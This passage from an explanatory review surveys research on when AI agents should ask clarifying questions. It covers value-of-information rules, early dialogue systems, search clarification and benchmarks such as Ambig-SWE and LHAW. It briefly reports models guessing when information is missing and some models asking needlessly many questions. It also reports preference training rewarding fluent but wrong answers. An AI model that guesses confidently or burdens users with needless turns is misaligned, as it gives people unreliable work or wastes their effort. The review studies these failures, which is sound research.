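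Dong and colleagues report that their rule matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they tuned the rivals for each condition and did not tune their own rule. But the results varied with the penalty subtracted from the score for each question. They scored the animal and medical games together, counting ten animal games for every diagnosis, so a perfect score before penalties was 20. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rule beat the best rival by 0.34 points when the penalty was 0.01 per question, and by 1.36 when it was 0.05. At a penalty of 0.10, the rule was 0.90 points behind. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0.

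In the shopping task, where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ran the agent and each question carried a penalty of 0.05, the agent scored 0.54 when it never asked and 0.52 when it calculated whether a question was worth asking. An accurate calculation shouldn't do worse on average than never asking, because it can also choose to stay silent. The model had probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses.

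### REVOIR step by step

Dong and colleagues' method starts from a given set of possible goals. REVOIR has a language model write the possible goals, so it can be used for open-ended requests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes.

In this test, REVOIR works with up to five guesses at what the user means and five candidate questions. It rates each guess from 0 to 10, rescales the ratings to add up to 1, and treats them as probabilities. For every combination of question and guess, the model plays a user with that intent and writes a reply, for up to 25 imagined replies. After each reply, it updates its guesses, drafts an answer to the original request, and scores the draft against the guesses.

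These scores give the value of asking. If $C$ is the cost to the user of reading the question and writing the reply,

$$V^{\text{ask}}(b) = \mathbb{E}_y[V^{\text{act}}(b_y)] - C.$$

To estimate the value of acting, REVOIR drafts an answer from its current guesses. If the user can correct the answer, REVOIR adds the expected value of a correction, estimating the chance of one as 1 minus the weight of the leading guess. For the quarterly report, that chance is $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. Acting is worth 7 immediately plus $0.3 \times (10 - 2) = 2.4$ from corrections, or 9.4 in total, as in the earlier calculation.

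When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct answers, REVOIR's questions fell from 5.6 per conversation to 2.6, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B and a generous allowance for long messages. Counting both answers and corrections, users stepped in 3.9 times. A version of REVOIR that instead maximised information gain asked 8.5 questions and needed 1.7 corrections.

The gains in accuracy were smaller. Without corrections, REVOIR's best score with this model was 0.55 out of 1, and the information-gain version's was 0.54. The model scored 0.49 when it answered immediately and 0.62 when it was given the reference answer to rephrase. Both versions were instructed to merge any two guesses that the same answer would satisfy, which helped the information-gain version by removing many of the irrelevant differences it would otherwise count.

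REVOIR also uses more computation than ReAct, a common way of prompting an agent to write out its reasoning before each action. Under its strictest message limit, REVOIR scored 0.54 with about two questions and 10,600 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. ReAct also scored 0.54, with almost four questions but only 2,600 tokens.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

Giving a model more time to think doesn't seem to make it work out the value of a question for itself. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, using ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the model asked very few questions, and its accuracy improved only slightly and inconsistently. The trends were similar with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers infer that the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer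 instead of considering whether to ask. All three are small models that had no special training in clarification for this test, so the result doesn't rule out training a model to use its reasoning differently.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also avoided asking by covering several interpretations in one answer. For the Santa question, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and two television versions. With more than minimal reasoning, its immediate answers scored higher than every method that asked questions, partly because the grading didn't penalise length. A person might find such an answer tiresome, but it is sometimes the sensible choice. If the finance agent can put calendar and fiscal figures side by side, and the effort of sorting through them lowers the answer's value by 0.5, the answer is still worth 9.5, more than either asking or waiting for a correction in the earlier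 example.

### The comparison with trained policies

REVOIR's largest advantage came on ADAPT, a simulated kitchen in which an agent makes breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B. "Known" people are simulated characters whose preferences were available for training or as examples, and "new" people were held back for testing.

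| Method | Known people (%) | New people (%) | Questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never ask | 27.5 | 28.6 | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1 | 36.8 | 2 |
| STaR-GATE (fine-tuned) | 34.1 | 33.5 | 2 |
| Reflection-DPO (fine-tuned) | 44.1 | 42.9 | 10 |
| Always ask | 52.1 | 50.8 | 22 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, no examples | 35.0 | 33.0 | 2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 51.5 | 49.5 | 2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 58.8 | 56.0 | 2 |
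| Told all preferences | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences. Reflection-DPO, the better of the two fine-tuned policies, satisfied about 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR's examples included the preferences of the known people it was tested on, so the 56% for new people better indicates how well it works for someone unfamiliar.

The rule for deciding when to ask doesn't seem to account for most of the gain. The two REVOIR versions without examples in the table use the same rule. The one that tracks a few complete profiles of what the person might like does about as well as ReAct, while the one that gives each preference its own probability does about 16 points better with roughly the same number of questions. The version with examples also beats the agent that always asks, even though that agent gets about eleven times as many answers. Much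 of REVOIR's score must therefore come from knowing what people typically want and planning breakfast around it.

REVOIR may also have stopped asking too soon. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set it to treat a question as worth asking if it expected the answer to raise the score by more than 0.05 percentage points. It still stopped after about two questions, although an agent that knew every preference scored 65.5%. The rivals had one advantage, because they could ask questions while they worked, whereas REVOIR had to ask all of its questions before it started cooking.

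The comparison gives little evidence about end-to-end training, because neither fine-tuned baseline used multi-turn reinforcement learning. Reflection-DPO compares each action the model takes with what a teacher that knows the user's preferences would do, or with a question that would have helped. It then trains on pairs of better and worse actions, so the policy never gets a score for a whole interaction. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite the multi-turn method of Wu and colleagues but don't test REVOIR against it.

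When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted Reflection-DPO to factual questions, training on 1,547 or 2,669 pairs produced policies that scored about 0.45, below the 0.49 that the same model scored by answering immediately. They suspect that the training rewarded the wrong thing. It favoured questions that made the wording of a reference answer more probable, which may have little to do with whether they helped the model write a good answer. The dataset was also small. This is evidence that a clarification policy can be hard to transfer to a new task, but a multi-turn reward avoids this mismatch between reward and answer quality because it scores the final result directly.

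Dong and colleagues object that reinforcement learning often needs a carefully designed simulator and training process for each task. REVOIR avoids the training, but on ADAPT it still needed a planner, a model to predict the kitchen's state after the plan, and a judge to score that state, as well as the separate probabilities for each preference.

### One step ahead

REVOIR and Dong and colleagues' rule both look only one question ahead, so they can undervalue a question that is useful mainly because of the next one. Suppose a fiscal report could follow any of ten equally likely templates and is worthless if it uses the wrong one. With the earlier probabilities and no corrections, asking which quarters the user wants is worth only $0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$, because the agent would still have to guess the template. If each question costs 1, the agent skips it and produces the calendar report, which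 is worth 7. Asking about the quarters and then, if necessary, the template costs 1.3 on average and leaves a net value of 8.7. A single question that covers both could solve this problem if the model generates it. A multi-turn reward could also teach a policy to ask the first question, because the reward would include the benefit of the second.

The users in these tests were also simulated. Nine people at Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' university read logged conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied the user. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 final answers it rejected. If real users are easier to satisfy, acting first is worth more than the tests suggest. REVOIR still performed fairly well when simulated users gave unhelpful replies to a fifth of its questions, such as "I don't remember exactly."

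In the question-answering tests, the same language model generated the guesses, assigned their probabilities, simulated the replies and scored the draft answers, so any overconfidence in the model carries over into the calculation. If the model gives fiscal quarters a probability of 0.02 when the true figure is 0.3, REVOIR values the question at 0.2 and won't ask it if the penalty for asking is 1, although the question is really worth 3. A developer could spot the 0.02 and correct it, but otherwise REVOIR can make the same mistake on every report because it doesn't learn from its results. A policy in training would lose reward each time it produced the wrong report.

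## What did earlier dialogue systems and search engines learn about asking?

Around 2000, long before large language models existed, researchers were training automated telephone services to decide when to ask callers questions. The designers had already listed everything the system might need to know, which made the problem much easier.

### Slots and actions

In a spoken dialogue system, a speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text and gives the text a confidence score. A program called the dialogue manager decides what to do next, and a synthesiser speaks the reply. The dialogue manager works from a list of slots, the pieces of information it needs to search a database. For a service that recommends days out, the slots might be the type of activity, the town and the time of day. A request is incomplete if any slot is empty.

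The dialogue manager records which slots it has filled and how reliable each value seems. It then picks from a short list of actions, such as asking for a slot's value, confirming a value ("Did you say you are interested in Lambertville?") or searching the database and answering.

Experts usually wrote the rules for choosing between these actions by hand, and they disagreed about what the rules should be. An open question such as "How may I help you?" lets a caller give every detail in one sentence, but a free-form reply is harder to recognise than the name of a town. Confirming every detail catches mistakes and reassures some callers, but it makes the call longer.

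### NJFun

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey. NJFun asked for the activity, the town and the time of day, in that order and at most twice each. It then searched its database without restricting the search on any detail it still lacked. The designers fixed the obvious steps, so NJFun only had to learn from real callers how openly to phrase a question and whether to confirm an answer.

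NJFun summarised each moment of a call with seven features, including the current slot, the recogniser's confidence (low, medium or high) and whether the call had run into trouble earlier. This gave 62 possible states. In 42 of them the system had two options, so there were $2^{42}$ possible policies, or more than four trillion.

To gather training data, 54 AT&T employees from outside the project called NJFun with six set tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. Whenever NJFun had two options, it picked one at random. The designers had made sure both options always made sense to the caller, so the system could complete the task even with random choices. This produced 311 complete calls.

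The reward came only at the end of the call. It was +1 if NJFun searched for exactly the activity, town and time in the task, and −1 otherwise. Singh and colleagues used the calls to estimate $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$, the average immediate reward. They then calculated the long-run value of each action:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

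Confirming a town earns no reward by itself, but it has a high value if it tends to lead to successful calls. In each state, the learned policy takes the action with the higher value.

That policy opened with "How may I help you?" and asked narrower questions if it had to ask again. It mostly asked callers to confirm values when the recogniser's confidence was low, but the cut-off varied with the slot and with how the call had gone so far. Singh and colleagues write that they would not have predicted its rules for asking again.

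Another 21 employees then made 124 calls to the system with the learned policy. The share of calls that ended in the right search rose from 52% to 64%. If the policy had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. A measure that gave credit for partly correct searches improved significantly. The callers' ratings did not change significantly.

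The gain came entirely from tasks people did once they had some experience. Success rose from 46% to 69% on each person's last four tasks. It fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, although that drop could easily be due to chance.

Random choices are also a weak baseline. Singh and colleagues estimated how well five hand-designed policies would have done from the training calls that happened to follow each one. The best hand-designed policy, which always asked open questions and always confirmed, averaged a reward of 0.27 over 11 calls. The learned policy averaged 0.67 over 12 such calls, but those calls had helped to select it. With the new callers it averaged 0.27, the same as the best hand-designed policy. NJFun is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can find a sensible policy for asking from a few hundred conversations, but weak evidence that this policy is better than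 a sensible hand-designed one.

NJFun's task was also narrower than an AI agent's task of finding out what a user wants. Callers followed written instructions that specified all three slots, so they already knew what they wanted. The system asked them to confirm their answers to catch speech recognition errors.

### Beliefs and a penalty for each turn

NJFun recorded one value for each slot, with a rough level of confidence. It could not combine two uncertain hearings of "Lambertville" into stronger evidence than one. Jason Williams and Steve Young addressed this in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Spoken Dialog Systems* (2007). They treated the caller's goal as hidden, as in an assistance game, and had the dialogue manager keep a probability for each possible goal.

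For example, suppose that Lambertville and Morristown are equally likely at first, and the recogniser picks the right town 70% of the time. If it returns "Lambertville", the probability of Lambertville rises to 0.7. If it returns "Lambertville" again, and its errors are independent, the probability rises to $0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09)$, or about 0.84. If it returns "Morristown" the second time instead, the probability goes back to 0.5.

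The reward in this research was usually a bonus for completing the task, such as 20 points, minus a small penalty for each turn, such as 1 point. These numbers determine when the system should confirm. Suppose it gives Lambertville a probability of $p$, and the caller will answer a confirmation question correctly. Searching immediately is worth $20p$, while confirming first is worth $20 - 1 = 19$, so the system should confirm whenever $p$ is below 0.95. If the penalty is 2 points, it should confirm only when $p$ is below 0.90. Designers no longer had to write the threshold themselves, but they still set it indirectly by choosing the bonus and the penalty.

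Calculating the best policy over every belief was practical only for very small systems. Williams and Young developed a method that chose actions based on a summary of the belief, such as the probability of the most likely value for each slot.

Training also required far more conversations than researchers could easily collect from people. Singh and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the number of states small. Others, including Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert in 2000, trained their systems on simulated users. The early simulators chose the user's next move at random, with probabilities that depended on the system's last question. Later ones gave the user a fixed goal and a list of things still to say. The simulator and the system usually exchanged moves such as "town = Lambertville" instead of full sentences, so researchers could run thousands of conversations with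 little computation. Pranav M R and colleagues trace their use of simulated users to this early work, although they use a language model to play the user.

### One good question in a search

A web search has no list of slots to fill. Someone who types "dinosaur" might want pictures, books or the website of a particular museum. A search page can cover several of these at once, but a voice assistant that reads out a single result has to choose one.

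In *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (2019), Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues measured how much a question could help. They started with 198 search topics from an existing test collection, which came with 762 more specific needs, called facets. Crowd workers looked through search results for each topic and wrote questions that an assistant might ask. Two experts removed bad and duplicate questions and added new ones for any facets the workers had missed. Other workers then answered the questions as if they had a particular facet in mind. The resulting dataset, Qulac, has 2,639 questions and more than 10,000 answers.

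To score a question, the researchers added it and its answer to the original search and ran the search again. The top result was relevant 19% of the time without a question and 50% of the time with the single best question. Finding the best question required knowing all the answers in advance, so 50% is an upper limit.

Their trained model, which had to choose a question without seeing the answer, did much worse. In a broader test that included later turns of a conversation, the top result was relevant 18% of the time without questions, 27% with the questions the model chose and 38% with the best questions. The model's questions improved the results for 45% of facets and made them worse for 19%.

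The search system couldn't ignore an unhelpful answer, because it added the words of every question and answer to the search. One user searched for "sit and reach test" to learn how to do the test properly. The system asked whether they wanted to know how to perform it, they said yes, and the results got much worse. Aliannejadi and colleagues suggest this happened because the exchange shared no words with the pages the user needed. So the value of a question depended partly on how well the system could use the answer.

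### The ClariQ challenge

Qulac tested which question to ask, but it fixed the number of questions in advance. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) describes ClariQ, a public challenge that also tested whether to ask. Entrants had to rate each request from 1 (no clarification needed) to 4 (impossible to answer without clarification), and separately pick a question from a fixed bank. "What is average charitable donation?" rated a 1, while "I'm looking for information on worm" rated a 4.

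In a second stage, the best systems talked to people and had to decide when to ask a question. The people rated how natural each question was as well as whether it was relevant. The organisers give the example of a user who types "Zurich zoo" and is asked whether they want to know how many elephants it has, which is a strange question even if the guess is right.

In *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (2021), Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues tested how well several language models, small by today's standards, could judge which requests needed clarification. Human annotators largely agreed on these judgments. On new topics, the best model scored 0.61 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of its judgments that were right with the share of the correct judgments it found.

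Choosing the question was also hard. On the test topics, the top result was relevant 23% of the time with no question, 43% with the best question, and 21 to 25% with the questions that trained models chose. The best of these models had reached 30% on the validation topics, against 21% with no question. That gain almost disappeared on the test topics, though there were only about 60 of them.

### How searchers responded

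Microsoft added clarifying questions to its search engine, Bing, in a panel above the results. Each panel had one question and up to five answers to click. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) covers 74.6 million occasions when Bing showed a panel. People could scroll past it without answering, so their clicks give some indication of which questions they found worthwhile.

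Specific questions such as "Who are you shopping for?" and "What are you trying to do?" got far more clicks than the most common type, the general "What would you like to know about…?" People who had typed a full question were about 64% more likely to use the panel than people who had typed other kinds of search.

Panels were about half as likely to get a click when a search term had several distinct meanings as when it had one meaning with several aspects. But in Qulac, searches with several meanings had gained more from a good question. The two findings are compatible because Qulac treated each facet as the need of a different user, while most real searchers often want the same meaning. Zamani and colleagues suggest that the top result often covers this meaning, so people skip the panel. A system that asks whenever a word is ambiguous would therefore ask many people who don't need the question.

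Zamani and colleagues give click rates only relative to the average, so we can't tell what share of searchers ignored the panels. They found that dissatisfaction, judged by signs such as quickly rewording a search, was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used a panel than across Bing as a whole. But these people chose to use the panel, and Bing didn't offer one for every search, so the panel may not have caused the difference. In *User Engagement Prediction for Clarification in Search* (2021), Sekulic, Aliannejadi and Crestani warn that clarification can make searchers less satisfied. They trained a model to predict how much people would engage with a panel, which could help a search engine decide when to display one.

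Clicks also helped systems learn which question to ask. Zamani and colleagues trained a model on clicks from about 137,000 searches to choose between several panels for the same search. On searches outside the training data, users engaged 92% more with its choices than with those of an earlier method that estimated how well a panel would clarify the search. This is evidence from real people that a system can learn to choose better questions, although a click doesn't prove that the answer helped.

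### Without a fixed list

These systems give some support to both sides of the dispute over AI agents. NJFun learned from the outcomes of whole calls when to confirm, as advocates of training would hope. But its policy was a table of 42 choices that was separate from the speech recogniser and that a developer could read and edit line by line. This is close to the learned but separate decision rule that Sun allows for.

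In both cases, people had decided in advance much of what the system could ask. NJFun's designers chose the slots and wrote every prompt. The search researchers didn't use slots, but the models in Qulac and ClariQ chose from a bank of questions that people had written, and most of Bing's questions followed a set of templates.

A language model can write any question, and the requests it receives can leave out almost anything. A slot-based system for quarterly reports might have slots for the type of quarter and the currency, but it would never ask about a subsidiary that closes its books in a different month unless a designer had thought of that. An agent without slots can ask about the subsidiary, but it has no list of what might be missing. The reward is also harder to define. NJFun's designers could check three values against the task description, but a report has no such short list of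 correct values. Pranav M R and colleagues avoid this problem by hiding details they already know.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* still treats clarification as a decision problem in which the user's goal is hidden, much as Williams and Young did. Its agent can think, ask or answer. But it chooses among these directly from the text of the conversation and keeps no explicit probabilities for what the user might mean, so a developer has none to inspect.

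## Why do language models guess instead of asking?

Language models can ask about what a request leaves out, but they usually answer straight away. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable reading. The answer to "Who played Annie?", for example, depends on the film version. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 asked for clarification most often, but did so on no more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

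Models may guess because they don't notice that anything is missing. To check this, Su and Cardie asked the same models whether each question was ambiguous, and most recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. That figure overstates their ability, because most also called many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that always said "ambiguous" would score 100%. In the main test, Su and Cardie also asked the models to answer directly, which discourages clarifying questions.

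Better evidence comes from GPT-4.1, one of the ten models. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) presents a clarification benchmark that scores whole conversations and penalises needless turns. GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible score, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. GPT-4.1 can therefore ask well, so lack of ability doesn't explain why it hardly ever asks by default.

### Rating one reply at a time

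Preference training is a more likely cause. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the standard method. People rank several possible replies, and a reward model turns their rankings into a score that serves as the reward for reinforcement learning.

Suppose a rater is comparing two replies to a request for the quarterly report, a finished report on calendar quarters and the question "Calendar or fiscal?" The question may lead to a better report, but the rater never sees it, so they are comparing a finished report with no report. Even a modest preference for the finished report could make questions rare, because reinforcement learning keeps pushing the model towards whichever kind of reply scores higher.

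*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common errors in preference data that would make this worse. Longer answers look more helpful to raters, and raters sometimes prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. A clarifying question is short, and raters compare it with an answer that sounds confident. People could rate whole conversations instead, but *InterMT* (2025) describes preference data for multi-turn conversations as underexplored.

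### Scoring a question by the answers it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, also suspect that this rating procedure leads models to guess, though they call this speculation. Unlike Su and Cardie, they tried changing the training.

Their example is the question "Who is the highest paid football player?" One user means soccer and expects Cristiano Ronaldo, while another means American football and expects Joe Burrow. If the model answers "Ronaldo" immediately, it satisfies one of the two users and scores 0.5. If it asks which sport they mean, it can satisfy both and score 1. If it asks which time period they mean, both users reply "currently" and the model still has to guess the sport, so it scores 0.5.

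In general, a question $q$ that $k$ different users might answer gets the score

$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i],$$

where $y_i$ is the answer that user $i$ expects, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer after that user's reply, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. A direct answer gets the share of users who expected it. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, so the model learns not to ask about the time period.

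Zhang and colleagues designed the scheme for human raters but simulated them in the experiment. They took real Google searches with acceptable answers recorded by annotators, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. A language model played these users. They then trained three small models on pairs of replies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one.

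The table gives F1 scores, this time out of 100, for the models' answers to 1,960 test questions. The single-reply reward model was trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons between individual replies.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always answers immediately | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after learning from example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
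| Always asks, DPO with a single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with scores from final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, DPO with scores from final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Scoring questions by the final answers beat the single-reply reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Both methods scored the same candidate questions, so the difference comes from the scoring. The result shows that a single-reply reward model is poor at picking a useful question. But both methods compared questions only with other questions, so the result doesn't directly test whether such a model prefers a full answer to any question at all.

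The evidence on when to ask is weaker. The version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask answered 44% of questions immediately and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the researchers made the choice at random, at the same rate. Its choices were somewhat better by another measure. On clear questions that it could get right, it correctly answered at once 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for random choice.

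Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model only to decide whether to ask, which is close to the external but learned decision rule that Sun allows for. This copy agreed with people more often about which questions were ambiguous (59.0% against 53.7%), but the final answers scored 0.4 points lower, at 23.9. The researchers suggest that the model trained on outcomes avoids asking when it couldn't use the reply. That would be a reason to keep the decision inside the model, but the difference in scores is too small to show which approach is better.

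Asking also helped on questions with only one correct answer, where Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered immediately and 38.3 when it asked first. Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest that clarifying questions help a model recover answers in general. However, the simulated user had access to the expected answer when it replied. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but other replies could still have given hints that a real person who doesn't know the answer couldn't give.

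### Training with nobody to ask

Agents may also guess because they learn from tasks that a program can check automatically. SWE-Bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 real software problems. Human annotators judged that each description contained enough information, tests determine whether the repair works, and there is no user to answer questions. If a model trains on tasks like these, asking a question uses up a turn and can't improve the result. Never asking is therefore the best policy during training, and the model may keep to it when a real user leaves something out.

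In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined how agents behave when the descriptions are incomplete. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 500 problems as short summaries that describe the general problem but omit the details needed to solve it. GPT-4o also played the user. In that role it had the original description and the locations of the files to change, and it answered "I don't have that information" when the description didn't cover a question.

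The researchers tested four models from 2024 (Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V2) and two from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder). With no instructions about interaction, all six worked without asking questions. In one experiment, each agent received either the full description or the vague one and could choose to ask. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent chose correctly, by asking about a vague description or not asking about a full one, under three prompts that encouraged questions increasingly strongly.

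| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 74 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60 | 84 | 76 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54 | 57 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 | 57 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 | 47 | 52 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Qwen 3 Coder scored 50% under every prompt, the same as an agent that never asks. Under the prompt that most strongly encouraged questions, Llama asked about 94% of the vague problems, but also about 93% of the clear ones. DeepSeek-V2 asked less as the prompts encouraged questions more strongly. These results are poor given how easy the test was. Its summaries were vaguer than most incomplete reports from real users, which tend to include code or error messages.

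In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions. This improved performance on the vague problems by up to 74% relative to working without interaction. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the performance it had with full descriptions, while DeepSeek-V2 recovered 59% and Llama 54%. The gain would be smaller for agents that decided for themselves whether to ask, since most of them rarely did.

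Qwen 3 Coder often skipped questions even when it was required to ask them, so the researchers added a stage in which it could only ask questions. Its results then improved significantly. But when the user told it which files to change, it still searched the code for them. It solved 52% of the problems where it had been given the file locations and 55% of the others. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that the model seems to follow a set routine for this type of benchmark.

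Qwen 3 Coder's silence fits the idea that training on complete tasks taught it never to ask. But the researchers observed finished models and didn't retrain any with a user present. Qwen 3 Coder performs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on the original benchmark, so strong coding ability alone doesn't explain why it doesn't ask. However, the two models' training could differ in many other ways.

### Longer tasks and newer models

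Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested models from late 2025 on longer tasks. Their method, which they published in February 2026, removes one or two pieces of information from a complete request. Each piece belongs to one of four types:

- The goal is what the agent should produce. In one payroll task, they removed the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings.
- Constraints are rules for the work, such as a budget or a date range.
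- Inputs are the files, data or systems to use.
- Context is background knowledge, such as what a company means by "qualified lead".

A language model picks out these pieces and estimates how much harm a wrong guess would do and how easily an agent could guess correctly. Because these estimates can be wrong, Pu and colleagues then run agents on each altered request several times and classify it by the results. A request is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed but the results vary, and benign if the agents reliably fill the gap themselves.

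Some alterations create a different but complete task. For example, "find all users aged 18 to 34" might become "find all users", which an agent can carry out without asking. Pu and colleagues remove these requests when every attempt reaches the same result and a judge model rates that result as satisfying the altered request. The final set has 285 requests from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (use of various software tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (programming).

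They then gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user. For the outcome-critical requests from MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 completed all of the original tasks, 14% with the information removed, and 70% when it could ask for it. A task counts as complete if at least one of three attempts succeeds. In the simulated office, the figures were 54%, 7% and 20%, so asking recovered much less of the loss. Pu and colleagues selected many of these requests because agents failed on them, so the drops don't indicate how often everyday requests go wrong.

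The models differed greatly in how often they asked. The table shows the percentage of attempts, across all the altered requests, in which each model used the tool.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 87 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 48 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 79 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | 18 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 32 | 0 |

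Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 79% of attempts at office tasks but only 11% of attempts at programming tasks. We'd expect this if training on automatically checked programming problems discourages questions. But the programming set also contained more benign requests, where there was less reason to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts on the same programming set, so its training didn't teach it to avoid asking questions about code.

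On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask questions, while Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 79%. But a judge model found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything. *One More Turn, Less Regret* reports a similar problem with K2-Think V2, which usually worked out what the user meant but took so many turns that its overall score was strongly negative. Guessing is therefore not a fixed trait of language models, and some of them now ask too much.

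The wording of a request also matters. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", Gemini 3 Flash completed 19% of the office tasks, compared with 30% when they deleted the detail. They suggest that a vague phrase encourages the agent to make a confident assumption, whereas a deletion may leave a gap that the agent notices.

### What developers tell their models

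Some models answer first because their developers tell them to. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German edition of a page dated 1 September, gives the standing instructions for Claude on Anthropic's website and in its phone apps. Claude is supposed to try "to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification". In an earlier version, Anthropic also told Claude to avoid asking more than one question per reply.

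This rule is reasonable for a chat, where acting first is often better because the user reads the answer immediately and can correct it in a few words. It would work badly for an agent that sends a report to a bank before anyone checks it. It also can't explain the results with Claude in *Ambig-SWE*, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran the agents in different software with their own prompts.

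OpenAI's guidance for actions with consequences is closer to a value-of-information calculation. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files, in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The assistant is supposed to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists another OpenAI guideline, which combines clarifying questions with stating assumptions. If an agent writes "I've used calendar quarters" at the top of a report, the user can catch a wrong guess much more easily.

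Even without further training, instructions can change how often a model asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer its questions or that the user was very busy and it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Across 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. The busy user's answers improved the results less overall but more per question.

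### Bad objectives or a limit of training?

These results are a good case for using external protocols, rather than the model's own judgment, to decide when models trained in 2024 and 2025 should ask, especially since a compulsory question stage helped even Qwen 3 Coder. But Su and Cardie, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, and Pu and colleagues all tested finished models rather than training models to ask. A model that learned from ratings of single replies, or from complete tasks with nobody to answer its questions, had little chance to learn that asking can lead to a better result.

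Only Zhang and colleagues changed the objective, and their models asked better questions when the score took the next turns into account. The models were small, the questions were factual, and the conversations allowed only one clarifying question, so the experiment doesn't prove that the approach works for agents. To show that training can't teach agents to ask, a researcher would have to train one on incomplete requests, provide someone to answer its questions, reward it for the final result minus a penalty for burdening the user, and find that it still guessed.

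## How can a reward at the end teach a question at the beginning?

An agent may ask on its first turn whether the user means the calendar year or the fiscal year, and deliver the report on its twentieth. If only the finished report is scored, the training algorithm has to work out how much the question contributed to that score. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. The simplest approach is to give every turn the same credit.

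### The same credit for every turn

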